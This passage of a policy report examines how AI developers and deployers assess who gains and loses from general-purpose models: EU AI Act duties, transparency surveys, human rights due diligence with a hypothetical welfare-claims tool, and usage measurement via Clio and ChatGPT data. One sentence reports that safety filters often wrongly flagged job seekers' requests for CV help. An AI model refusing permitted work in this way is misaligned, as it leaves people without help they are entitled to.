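The Act imposes further duties on developers of models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, these developers must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

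The legal definition of systemic risk is wide enough to include discrimination. It covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale through the value chain, and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can result from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to interests such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions models that lead to harmful bias and discrimination.

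The Code's chapter on safety and security, however, singles out four risks that every signatory with such a model must treat as systemic:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Signatories assess discrimination under a separate procedure. The signatory first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples in the Code's appendix include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. The appendix also lists discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk. The signatory then examines the nature and sources of each possible risk and decides which ones are systemic. It must analyse the risk of discrimination in depth, define an acceptable level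 and keep the risk below that level only if it decides that the risk is systemic.

The developer of the screening model could make a serious argument that discrimination falls outside the definition, which requires a link to advanced capabilities, because small and old models discriminate too. But hundreds of employers will rely on a highly capable model to screen applications, and all of them will then make the same mistakes about the same people. This is a clear example of a harm that spreads at scale through the value chain. The developer could defend either decision, and the Code lets it decide first, although the EU's AI Office can challenge its reasoning.

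The four risks arguably deserve priority. A biological attack could kill a great many people, and no employer or benefits office that uses the model can prevent it. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk recruitment systems. But an applicant who wants to rely on these laws needs evidence, and a product builder needs to know what to correct. Both may depend on tests that the model's developer is best placed to run.

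Even a developer that treated discrimination as a systemic risk might not show employers the results. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and promise to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have announced any use of these powers to address discrimination. That isn't surprising after four months, but it leaves the duty to explain a model's limitations to product builders without an authoritative interpretation.

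### What developers report about social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of what developers publish. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them written entirely by third parties. The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. On each subject, a report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for results explained in enough detail to understand.

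Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third parties' evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They collected developers' reports regardless of content, so a report scored zero on every subject it didn't cover. They found the third-party papers by searching for work on each of the seven subjects, and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A paper about bias will contain more detail on bias than a general release report. The scores also measure how fully a source describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

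The differences between developers are easier to interpret, because the researchers collected all the release reports in the same way. On bias, Google averaged 2.0, OpenAI 1.47, Anthropic 1.22 and Mistral 0.27. On unequal performance, the topic a distributional assessor most needs to know about, Google averaged 1.33, OpenAI 1.18, Anthropic 0.67 and Mistral 1.36. A score of 2 requires concrete results, so the typical report in this sample gave an employer little usable information.

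Reporting on bias has also become less detailed at some companies. Meta evaluated bias thoroughly for its early models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for the most recent one in the study. The trend across the industry is less regular. The quarterly average for bias reporting fell to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024 and was back at 1.09 a year later, though that quarter had only 11 models.

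Interviews with ten people who work for developers suggest why. One said bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that companies often run evaluations only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said that companies focus on toxic content because it can damage their reputation, and that bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to that risk. Ten people can't speak for the whole industry, but their account fits the scores, since sensitive content was the subject developers covered most consistently.

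Developers reported least on the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators, which only 15 of their 186 reports (about 8%) mentioned. Not knowing how a model will be used doesn't excuse this omission, because most of the effect on these workers has already happened by the time of release. The workers are an affected group in the sense of a distributional assessment, and the developer, or a contractor it pays, knows who they are, where they live and what they earn. Much the same is true of the energy and water used in training. Outsiders can't discover any of this without the developer's help, although they can test a finished model for bias.

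### What developers disclose about use

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators, including some on what developers disclose about the use of their models. Each indicator is worth one point. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

The fall of 17 points exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. The Index also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. These four averaged 21.5, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take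 part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

The indicators for usage data and impact bear directly on *n*, the number of people each use reaches. Companies earned on average 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and Meta, scored zero on usage data, and no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Stanford HAI writes in its summary of the Index that the companies share little or no information about the societal impact of their models.

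Even if a company got full marks, most of *n* would still be unknown. The indicators cover categories of use, statistics by country or region, the split between consumers and businesses, and the largest business and government customers, but not use by income, gender or ethnicity. One indicator covers whether the company has published an assessment of the model's benefits, but none of the impact indicators covers an assessment of who lost.

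A developer can also score high by disclosing what it doesn't know. The researchers now give the point to a company that lacks the information if it admits this and names the party that has it. Writer scored 100% for usage data and IBM 80%, yet both disclosed that they lack key information from deployers about how intensively people use their models and for what purposes. The disclosure is useful because an assessor then knows to ask the deployers, but it provides no figures for the formula.

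### Who runs the tests in system cards

Readers of a system card also need to know who produced the results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to their funders. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same outside organisations evaluate models from multiple developers, and some receive money from those developers.

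This does not contradict the finding of Reuel and colleagues that outsiders do the more thorough work, because the two studies looked at different kinds of outsider. Reuel and colleagues mostly counted academic papers and public rankings that appeared after a model's release. They left out joint evaluations with outside research organisations such as METR because these deal with subjects such as biological weapons. An employer who reads only the system card will therefore miss much of the best independent work on bias. That work takes some searching to find, and there may be little of it, since independent researchers concentrate on popular models from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China.

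The results also need context about how and under what conditions the evaluators did their work. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports and found that they give this context inconsistently. It proposes recording it in a separate card about the evaluation. For the screening model, such a card could record who wrote the test CVs, what instructions the model received, and whether the developer could veto publication.

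### Does disclosure change anything?

Sceptics can argue that this paperwork does little for the people affected. Applicants don't read system cards, and a recruiter who pastes CVs into an assistant probably doesn't either. One of FRA's interviews showed that even an employer that checks its system for bias may change nothing afterwards. A developer that chooses its own tests can also fill a card with reassuring results. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of the people who create it, and that standards were unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near term.

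Mitchell and colleagues' second example card describes a model that scores how toxic a comment is, which moderators use to find abuse. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Users complained, the developers worked on the problem, and the fifth version treated the groups much more equally. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card with results for each term might have revealed the problem earlier. The case shows that a developer can correct a bias once it has measured it by group. But users found this bias, so the case doesn't show that publishing a card would have been enough.

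Outside pressure can lead companies to disclose more. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the Index itself. Nobody has measured whether such disclosures reduce harm.

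A deployer can assess some of a system's effects without information from the developer, so the usual reply to the sceptics, that it can't assess the system at all without this information, is slightly overstated. A city council can run its own name-swap test on the assistant it has bought, and the result will be more relevant than the developer's because the council can use its own instructions and its own kind of vacancy. But it can't test every combination of sensitive attributes in every language that applicants use, and it can use the developer's results to decide which to test first. It also can't find out some facts by testing, such as where the training data came from.

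The objection is therefore strongest against averages published for a general audience, and weak against specific results given to someone who has to act on them. A recruitment software firm has legal duties concerning bias, and from December 2027 a city council will have to name the specific risks to its applicants. Annex XII would help both more if it required developers to pass on any results they have broken down by group, with the task and language of each test, and to list the main conditions they didn't test. Developers might avoid testing under such a rule, so they would also need a duty to run a few basic tests. They could meet both requirements without foreseeing every use.

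## Human rights due diligence along the value chain

A developer that finds a gap between groups still has to decide what to do about it. Human rights due diligence is a procedure for making such decisions. The company continually looks for human rights harms it is involved in, including those caused by its suppliers and customers, and tries to stop them.

Human rights due diligence comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. A company should assess its actual and potential effects on people's rights, act on the findings, track whether the action works, and communicate the results. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should also help to remedy it. The company should keep repeating the assessment because its products and customers change.

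### Severity

No large company can deal with every harm at once. The Guiding Principles tell companies to begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. Severity has three parts:

- scale, or how grave the harm is for each person
- scope, or how many people it reaches
- irremediability, or how hard it is to undo

Scope resembles *n* in the formula from the first section, and scale resembles a negative *v*. The formula has no separate term for irremediability. For example, a family whose benefits stop by mistake for two months can get the money back later, but perhaps not the flat it lost in the meantime.

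The OECD (2026) also considers likelihood in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. If a model poses one severe but unlikely risk and one mild but likely risk, the developer should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time.

A developer can begin human rights due diligence before it knows the specific uses of its model, such as which welfare office will buy a product based on it. It can start with the people who have most to lose, such as those who depend on the state for their rent, and ask how the model might affect them. It then ranks the possible harms and considers its leverage, meaning its ability to change the behaviour of whoever might cause them. The OECD recognises that a general-purpose model may link its developer to harm caused by hundreds or thousands of business customers. It advises such companies to identify the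 general areas of greatest risk and examine those first.

However, the ranking is not very informative until somebody specifies at least a few uses. BSR, the consultancy that assessed Facebook's role in Myanmar, had this problem in *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025). It could estimate scope from the number of users, but scope was nearly always "very large". Scale and irremediability varied too much with the situation to judge except at a high level, and BSR considered an analysis of likelihood less informative for a whole technology than for a specific product.

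### Causing, contributing and being linked

What a company should do about a harm depends on how closely it is involved. The examples below come from the OECD.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A company trains a model on its users' private data without properly informing them, and the model leaks the data | Stop and provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | A company sells software for monitoring staff to a firm with a record of unlawful union busting, which uses it to find and dismiss organisers | Stop contributing, help with the remedy, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm |
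| It is directly linked to the harm | A company building a skin cancer detector buys images from a supplier whose labelling work damages its employees' mental health | Use its leverage to make the supplier act |

A company's contribution to a harm has to be substantial, but it can consist of making somebody else's harmful act easier or more attractive. A company that is only linked to a harm has no responsibility to provide a remedy, though it may choose to help.

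The OECD also varies the second example. The same company gives a university access to its monitoring software for a study of productivity, and the university secretly uses it to monitor its own staff. The company does not substantially facilitate this harm, because the stated use was harmless and the university gave no cause for concern. The company's responsibility therefore depends on what it could have foreseen.

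Knowing little about its customers does not necessarily excuse the developer of a general-purpose model, because the OECD expects companies to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a company's involvement can change over time. If the maker of the cancer detector keeps buying images and does nothing for the labellers, it may go from being linked to the harm to contributing to it. Likewise, a developer that could plead ignorance at release will find this harder after a year of complaints.

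### A welfare tool from sale to remedy

In a hypothetical case, a software company pays for API access to a developer's model and builds a tool that reads welfare claims and recommends whether to approve them. A benefits office buys the tool.

The developer's assessment begins when the software company applies for access. New business customers fill in a short questionnaire about what they plan to build. The company answers "welfare decisions", so the developer looks more closely, because the OECD lists access to essential public services as a potentially high-risk use. The developer and the company then write test claims that the office ought to approve, half in fluent language and half with the mistakes of people writing in a second language. The tool wrongly recommends refusing 3% of the fluent claims and 9% of the others.

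The office expects 8,000 eligible claims a year from fluent writers and 2,000 from second-language writers. If officials follow every recommendation, they will wrongly refuse 240 people in the first group and 180 in the second. The harm is grave because claimants may be unable to pay for food or rent, and some of it is hard to undo. The developer also asks organisations that advise claimants what else could go wrong, and they warn that many people who are refused never appeal.

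The benefits office would cause the harm by refusing the claims. The software company would probably contribute to it, because it designed the tool for this purpose. If the developer sold ordinary access and had no reason to suspect a problem, it would probably only be linked to the harm. But now that it knows about the 9%, it would move closer to contributing if it said nothing and kept selling access.

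The developer can train the model on more text by second-language writers, which may also help those writers in other uses of the model. It can also use its leverage over the software company, since the tool won't work without the API. For instance, it could require the company to send every recommended refusal to an official for a full review, and to halve the error rate within six months or lose access.

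Some other measures could backfire. A model that refused to discuss welfare at all couldn't help claimants with their forms. BSR similarly notes that a chatbot for children shouldn't say "I will kill you", but a tool for writing fiction may need to. Cutting off the software company is a last resort, because everybody's payments could be late if the office no longer has enough staff to process claims by hand. The OECD asks companies to consider such effects before ending a business relationship.

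The developer would have much less leverage if it had released an open model. According to BSR, a developer can do almost nothing to reduce the risk once other people have downloaded or re-released an altered version of such a model.

To track the results, the developer repeats the test after six months. The error rate for second-language writers has fallen to 4%, which would mean 80 wrongful refusals a year instead of 180. But the test covers only recommendations, and the office has the records of what officials decided. The office's appeal figures omit everyone who gave up, so it would have to recheck a random sample of refusals and share the results, broken down by group.

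Communication includes giving the software company and the office the test results they need, and telling claimants that a tool played a part in the decision and how they can challenge it. The developer can also publish a summary. The OECD lets companies protect trade secrets but still expects them to make an honest effort to inform the people affected.

To remedy the harm, the office reopens the refusals and pays the missing benefits, and perhaps compensates people who fell into debt. The developer should help if it contributed to the harm, or press the other two organisations to act if it was only linked to it. BSR recommends a single point of contact for remedies that involve several organisations, so that a claimant doesn't have to deal with three organisations that blame one another.

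### How the OECD divides the work

The OECD's guidance for multinational companies sets out six steps. The first is to make responsible conduct part of the company's policies and management, and the others largely match the steps in the welfare case. The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do.

| Group | Members | Examples of what they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Providers of data, labelling, computing power or capital | Find out what AI their customers are developing, and ask those with high-risk systems how they deal with the risks |
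| Developers and operators | Companies that design, build, test, release or run AI systems | Keep a register of systems, consult affected people, flag high-risk sales, restrict some uses and monitor the rest |
| Users | Companies in any sector that use AI in their work or products | List all their uses of AI, examine the riskier ones, run their own tests and involve their workers |

A company can belong to more than one group. An employer that buys a finished recruitment tool is a user, but one that adapts a model for its own recruitment could also belong to the second group. Most of the examples in the guidance cover this second group.

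Under this division, no company can pass its responsibility to others, and the OECD states that each should do its part. But what is expected of a company can vary with its size and involvement. A small software company can share the cost of due diligence with others in its industry. A company with hundreds of AI systems may not be able to consult affected people about each one, so it can consult them on general questions and save detailed consultation for high-risk products. The general consultation is similar to the broad panels discussed earlier and has the same weaknesses.

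The OECD also suggests concentrating on "control points", the few companies in a value chain that deal with many others. Developers of foundation models may be among them. An employer could save a lot of work by checking whether the developer does proper due diligence instead of investigating every company behind its recruitment tool. But if the developer's due diligence is inadequate, the employer may have little leverage to change it. The OECD acknowledges that there are so few developers of general-purpose AI that leaving one can be difficult or impossible. In the welfare case, the developer could threaten to cut off the software company, but the software company would have much less influence by threatening to leave.

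### When the deployer is a public body

The OECD's guidance applies to companies, not to public bodies such as benefits offices, which have duties under human rights law instead. Public bodies' mistakes can be especially serious because people can't switch to another provider. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) describes two welfare cases. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting benefit fraud raised doubts about whether the public sector could use AI without violating rights. The government later set up a public register of algorithms and a procedure for assessing their effects on fundamental rights. In Nigeria, a COVID-19 cash payment programme used automated criteria, such as owning a mobile phone and having a bank account, that may have excluded people who needed the money.

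Neither case involved a general-purpose model, and the Working Group mostly considered systems built for specific tasks. But the Nigerian case shows a distributional problem that an accuracy test could miss. A system can apply its criteria perfectly and still exclude the poorest applicants, because they are the least likely to have a phone or bank account.

The Working Group also found that responsibility tends to shift down the value chain. For example, Spain's national football league was fined for allegedly failing to assess the data protection risks of biometric systems in stadiums. It replied that it wasn't responsible for processing the data.

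In June 2026, the UN human rights office published a report calling on states to require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring under real conditions, according to CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. The office also wants states to regulate the whole value chain, including developers, deployers and data brokers. In areas it considers high-risk, such as welfare administration, it says states should not use a system if they can't effectively reduce its risks.

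Two of the recommendations would be particularly useful for a distributional assessment. The office wants due diligence to detect harm that builds up across a group, as well as harm to individuals. It also wants governments to remove legal barriers such as excessive claims of trade secrecy, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, a summary of the same report. In the welfare case, removing these barriers might help a rejected claimant's lawyer obtain the test results. But each state decides whether to follow the recommendations.

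The office also runs the B-Tech project, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. The project worked with BSR to produce three papers on generative AI: one on the value of the Principles for developing and using the technology responsibly, one that classifies the risks to human rights, and one on what companies do in practice. BSR based its own assessment on these papers.

### What BSR's assessment found

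BSR set out to assess the generative AI value chain from data suppliers to individual users, excluding hardware and data centres, without focusing on a particular product. It drew on published research, interviews with people from every part of the chain, and its own unpublished assessments of particular products. It also consulted academics, technical experts and civil society organisations, including digital rights groups. Its account of the consultation mentions no interviews with rejected job applicants, welfare claimants or others whom AI had harmed. Under the Guiding Principles, a company may consult experts and advocates instead when it can't reach affected people directly, but the affected people might have named other harms.

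BSR selected six groups of rights that generative AI is especially likely to affect: equality and non-discrimination; access to information; privacy; economic, social and cultural rights; bodily integrity; and freedom of thought and opinion. It then worked out how each part of the value chain might be connected to a harm. One of its examples is a chatbot that screens CVs and favours men:

1. A data supplier provides more CVs from well-qualified men than from well-qualified women, and doesn't mention this in its documentation.
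2. The developer does nothing to correct the resulting bias in its model.
3. A product builder turns the model into a screening tool without testing it for bias, and sells it to the public sector.
4. The tool has a manual mode that hides names and countries of origin, but the deployer doesn't train its staff to use it.
5. The staff trust the tool's results and reject too many women.

Any of the five could have reduced the harm, so each can blame the other four. But the example is hypothetical, and BSR didn't measure how much each step adds to the bias. To find out where a correction would do the most good, an assessor would have to test the system with one step changed at a time.

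BSR concludes that a developer may be unable to remove all the risks from a foundation model, and that trying may be a mistake, because the same output can be harmful in one product and useful in another. Deployers know more about how the model is used, but they often lack the money and technical skill to fix a problem. Developers and deployers may never speak, especially if a reseller stands between the product builder and the deployer. A benefits office could then notice that its AI tool disadvantages some claimants but not know whom to tell.

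Developers have more influence over their data suppliers, because they pay them. BSR advises developers to use this influence early, since retraining a finished model is expensive. This part of due diligence hardly depends on how the model is eventually used, so a developer can require decent pay for data labellers, or ask for text by second-language writers, before it has any customers.

Some of the companies that BSR studies also support it. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are among its members, and people from OpenAI and Google commented on the assessment. These contacts give BSR knowledge that outsiders lack, but they are also a reason for independent checks.

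Readers can seldom check human rights assessments of AI themselves. BSR has carried out more than 120 human rights assessments of technology products, company procedures and business operations, including several on generative AI products. But it reported in February 2025 that companies and consultants had published few AI assessments in full. The published example it gives, from Microsoft, covers the company's cloud and AI services for businesses, not a particular model. It is unclear whether any developer has published a full assessment of a single general-purpose model. Companies that buy AI don't seem to be far ahead. Many of those that the UN Working Group consulted were still at an early stage of identifying AI's effects on human rights.

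### Harms without benefits

Human rights due diligence doesn't add up gains and losses, so it can't produce the total that a distributional assessment is meant to find. The Guiding Principles allow companies to promote human rights as well as respect them, but the good they do in one place doesn't offset harm elsewhere. BSR lists the possible benefits of generative AI, but it analyses how members of the value chain are connected to the risks, not to the benefits.

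This rule makes sense because, in the screening and tutoring example, group Y's total could hide the applicants whom the model wrongly rejected. Under the Guiding Principles, a company can't use the pupils' gains to excuse leaving those applicants without help.

The method also takes some benefits into account. If a model works badly in a minority language, speakers of that language miss out on its benefits, which BSR counts as a risk to equality. The OECD also lets companies consider a system's benefits when they choose between ways of reducing a risk. In the welfare case, the developer could prefer extra reviews to a shutdown because the tool pays most claimants sooner. But if a tool works equally well for everyone and mainly saves time for people who were already well off, a company doing due diligence may find nothing to report, even though a finance ministry would want to know who gained.

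### Small harms to many people

Ranking harms by severity can also leave small, widespread losses at the bottom of the list. Suppose each of the 420 wrongful refusals reduces a claimant's welfare by 100 units, or 42,000 in total. Suppose the same model also gives slightly worse everyday advice to 2 million speakers of a minority language, who lose 0.1 units each, or 200,000 in total. The total loss from worse advice is almost five times as large, but a company that ranks by severity may well address the refusals first.

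Many people would agree with that order, because losing the rent is worse than getting a mediocre recipe, however many people get one. Scope is also part of severity, so the 2 million count too. But neither the Guiding Principles nor the OECD's guidance explains how to weigh scale against scope, so two careful companies could rank the same harms differently. The OECD asks companies to explain their ranking and discuss it with affected people, which at least lets others dispute it.

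Ranking harms only determines the order in which companies address them, and companies are supposed to move on to lesser harms once they have dealt with the worst. But a developer that releases new models every few months may always have more urgent harms to address. The minority language speakers could then lose a little from every product built on the model without their losses ever becoming a priority. The UN human rights office's call to look for harm that accumulates in a group addresses this problem, but finding such harm would require somebody to add up the effects of many products.

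### A guidance that names few risks

Civil society groups and trade unions spent two years trying to strengthen the OECD's guidance on responsible AI. One of these groups, OECD Watch, argues in *A new OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI falls short* that the guidance fails to set out the wide range of harm AI can do to people and the environment, and that it doesn't address governments as users, and possible misusers, of AI. OECD Watch still considers the guidance useful because it applies all six due diligence steps to AI and stresses consultation with affected people throughout.

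The OECD left a full list of risks out of its guidance so that the guidance wouldn't become outdated. It refers companies to other frameworks and gives examples of high-risk uses and severe harms, including a biased welfare system that cancels payments to thousands of families. But a list might have lasted longer than the OECD feared, because Li and colleagues found few new kinds of harm in their incident reports. Companies new to the subject would probably benefit from a list, as long as they didn't treat it as complete. The OECD plans to publish examples for particular risks and users online, which could fill part of the gap.

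### Voluntary standards and the EU directive

The OECD's guidance is voluntary, and the Guiding Principles don't bind companies by themselves. A developer that ignores both may lose some customers, but it won't be fined for that alone. People who believe a company has violated the OECD's standards can complain to a National Contact Point, a government office that promotes the standards. Companies can also make due diligence binding on one another by contract, as the developer did in the welfare case, but only if the stronger party wants it.

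In 2024 the EU made part of the process compulsory for large companies through its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. The directive covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its suppliers, but only a few downstream activities, mainly the distribution, transport and storage of products on the company's behalf. It generally excludes what customers do with a product, which the Guiding Principles and the OECD include.

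Later changes did not close this gap. In 2025 legislators postponed the first duties by a year, to July 2028. In early 2026 they postponed them again, to July 2029, and raised the thresholds. The directive now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees (previously 1,000) and a turnover above €1.5 billion (previously €450 million), and to foreign companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion in the EU. Legislators also dropped an EU-wide rule on liability to victims, which leaves compensation claims to national law.

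From 2029, a very large developer may therefore have a legal duty to find out how its suppliers treat the people who label its data, but it will generally have no duty under the directive to find out how a customer's tool affects welfare claimants. An EU developer with 300 employees will have neither duty, even if its model is used in deciding more claims.

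## Measuring who uses a model and for what

After release, a developer that runs its own model receives every request and can count how many concern job applications, fractions or cooking. These counts are the most direct evidence on *n*, the number of people in each group whom each use reaches. But the requests also contain private details about people's illnesses, quarrels and business plans, and there are too many for people to read. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Developers therefore have language models classify a sample of the conversations, and publish only totals.

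### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its assistant, Claude. It works in seven steps:

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations.
2. A language model answers questions about each one, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
3. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into groups on that basis.
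4. It discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A language model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
6. A language model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private.
7. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with writing assistance and work down to help with a dark comedy.

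The minimum number of accounts in step 4 prevents one very active user from forming a group alone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum size.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups, even though the researchers counted anything that could identify a village of 100 people as private. They acknowledge that the audit does not formally guarantee privacy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which a large developer can easily afford.

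Clio can discover uses that nobody had listed in advance. For example, it showed that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about elder care. It also showed that Anthropic's safety filters often wrongly flagged job seekers' requests for help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. A developer listing possible harms before release could easily have missed this problem.

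OpenAI instead uses a fixed list of categories. Chatterji and colleagues had one automated tool remove personal details from each message and another assign it to one of 24 categories, such as tutoring or translation. The second tool also received up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" means little on its own. A fixed list makes months easier to compare, but a new kind of use may go unnoticed in a broad category or "other".

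### How wrong labels distort rare uses

An accuracy of 94% is good enough for common topics but can be misleading for rare ones. Suppose 1% of conversations involve screening job applicants. A classifier recognises 94% of these, but it also wrongly puts 1% of all other conversations into the same category. The measured share is then

0.01 × 0.94 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.93%,

almost twice the true share. If *q* is the measured share, *t* the share of true cases that the classifier recognises and *f* the share of other conversations that it wrongly includes, the developer can correct the result:

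p = (q − f) / (t − f) = (0.0193 − 0.01) / (0.94 − 0.01) = 1%.

The developer first has to find *t* and *f* by comparing the classifier's labels with people's. Chatterji and colleagues did this with WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users had agreed to share them. But Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat has unusually many requests for image-generation prompts, so the classifier's error rates may differ on ChatGPT. They may also differ between groups. If a classifier misses screening more often in Polish than in English, for example, the totals will understate how many Polish applicants the model affects.

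### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude to do

The largest published set of figures is OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers July 2024 to September 2026. It draws on a million messages a month from adults with individual ChatGPT accounts. The figures below come from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* by Rijo (2026), who went through all 24 files.

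| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring and health advice | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
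| From users aged 65 or over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

A falling share doesn't mean that a use reaches fewer people. Chatterji and colleagues found that work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025, while their number rose from 213 million to 716 million a day. A share may also fall because people have switched to other products for that use. Programmers, for instance, increasingly use specialised coding tools, which these figures leave out.

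Even figures from the same company aren't always comparable. Chatterji and colleagues put non-work use at 73% of messages in June 2025. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revised series puts it at 67.8% in September 2026. Combining the two would suggest that non-work use had declined, but the revised series alone shows it rising from 48.4% in July 2024.

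Anthropic's figures show a different mix of uses. For the March edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from its consumer app and its API between 5 and 12 February. In the app, 35% of conversations involved tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs. OpenAI's nearest category accounts for 4.6% of ChatGPT messages. The categories don't match exactly, but the difference is large enough to show that a developer can't assume another developer's usage data apply to its own model.

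In the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) samples conversations every day instead of for one week per report, which shows how much the choice of week matters. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic also classifies what people get out of a conversation, most commonly explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

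### Women, older people and poorer countries

Neither company knows most users' gender. OpenAI infers it from first names and counts only names that belong to one gender in more than 95% of cases. It also excludes countries where it can't classify at least half of the names. The 51.8% in the table is therefore an estimate for people whose names are easy to classify. It also averages over large national differences. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users with feminine names send more messages than those with masculine names in countries including Brazil and Poland, while use in Pakistan and Bangladesh is heavily male.

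Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to data on how the same people used Claude between mid-May and early June 2026. Only 12% of respondents were women, but the share among all Claude users may differ because some people are more likely to answer surveys and Anthropic left out infrequent users. After adjusting for occupation, Anthropic found that the share of sessions in the programming tool Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. Women also handed over whole tasks less often and spent more time in the chat.

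Age is easier to measure because OpenAI's users can state it, but the company excludes everyone under 18 from the data. In the first section's example of schools using a model as a tutor, most of the pupils would be missing. Tutoring and teaching accounted for about 10% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied, and all of those messages came from accounts that belonged to adults or gave no age.

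There is only indirect evidence about users' incomes. Anthropic estimates the value of a task from the average wage of Americans who do it for a living. The average value fell from $49.30 an hour in November 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026, partly because people asked more simple questions about topics such as sport and the weather. But the wage for a task can differ from the user's own wage, as when a cleaner asks about an employment contract, which is a lawyer's task. Chatterji and colleagues came closer to measuring income by matching about 130,000 users with public information on their jobs and education. An outside company held this information and released only totals for groups of at least 100 users. Educated people in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work. These results don't show how many poor people use ChatGPT or what they use it for.

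OpenAI and Anthropic also report different trends between countries. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that countries with low use per person are catching up, and that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose furthest in the rankings in the second quarter. Use of Claude became slightly more concentrated: the 20 countries with the most use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February, up from 45% three months earlier. Rankings and growth rates can overstate poor countries' gains. A rise from 1 user per 1,000 people to 5 is fivefold growth, but it adds far fewer users per head than a rise from 200 to 300.

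### From shares of messages to a group's use mix

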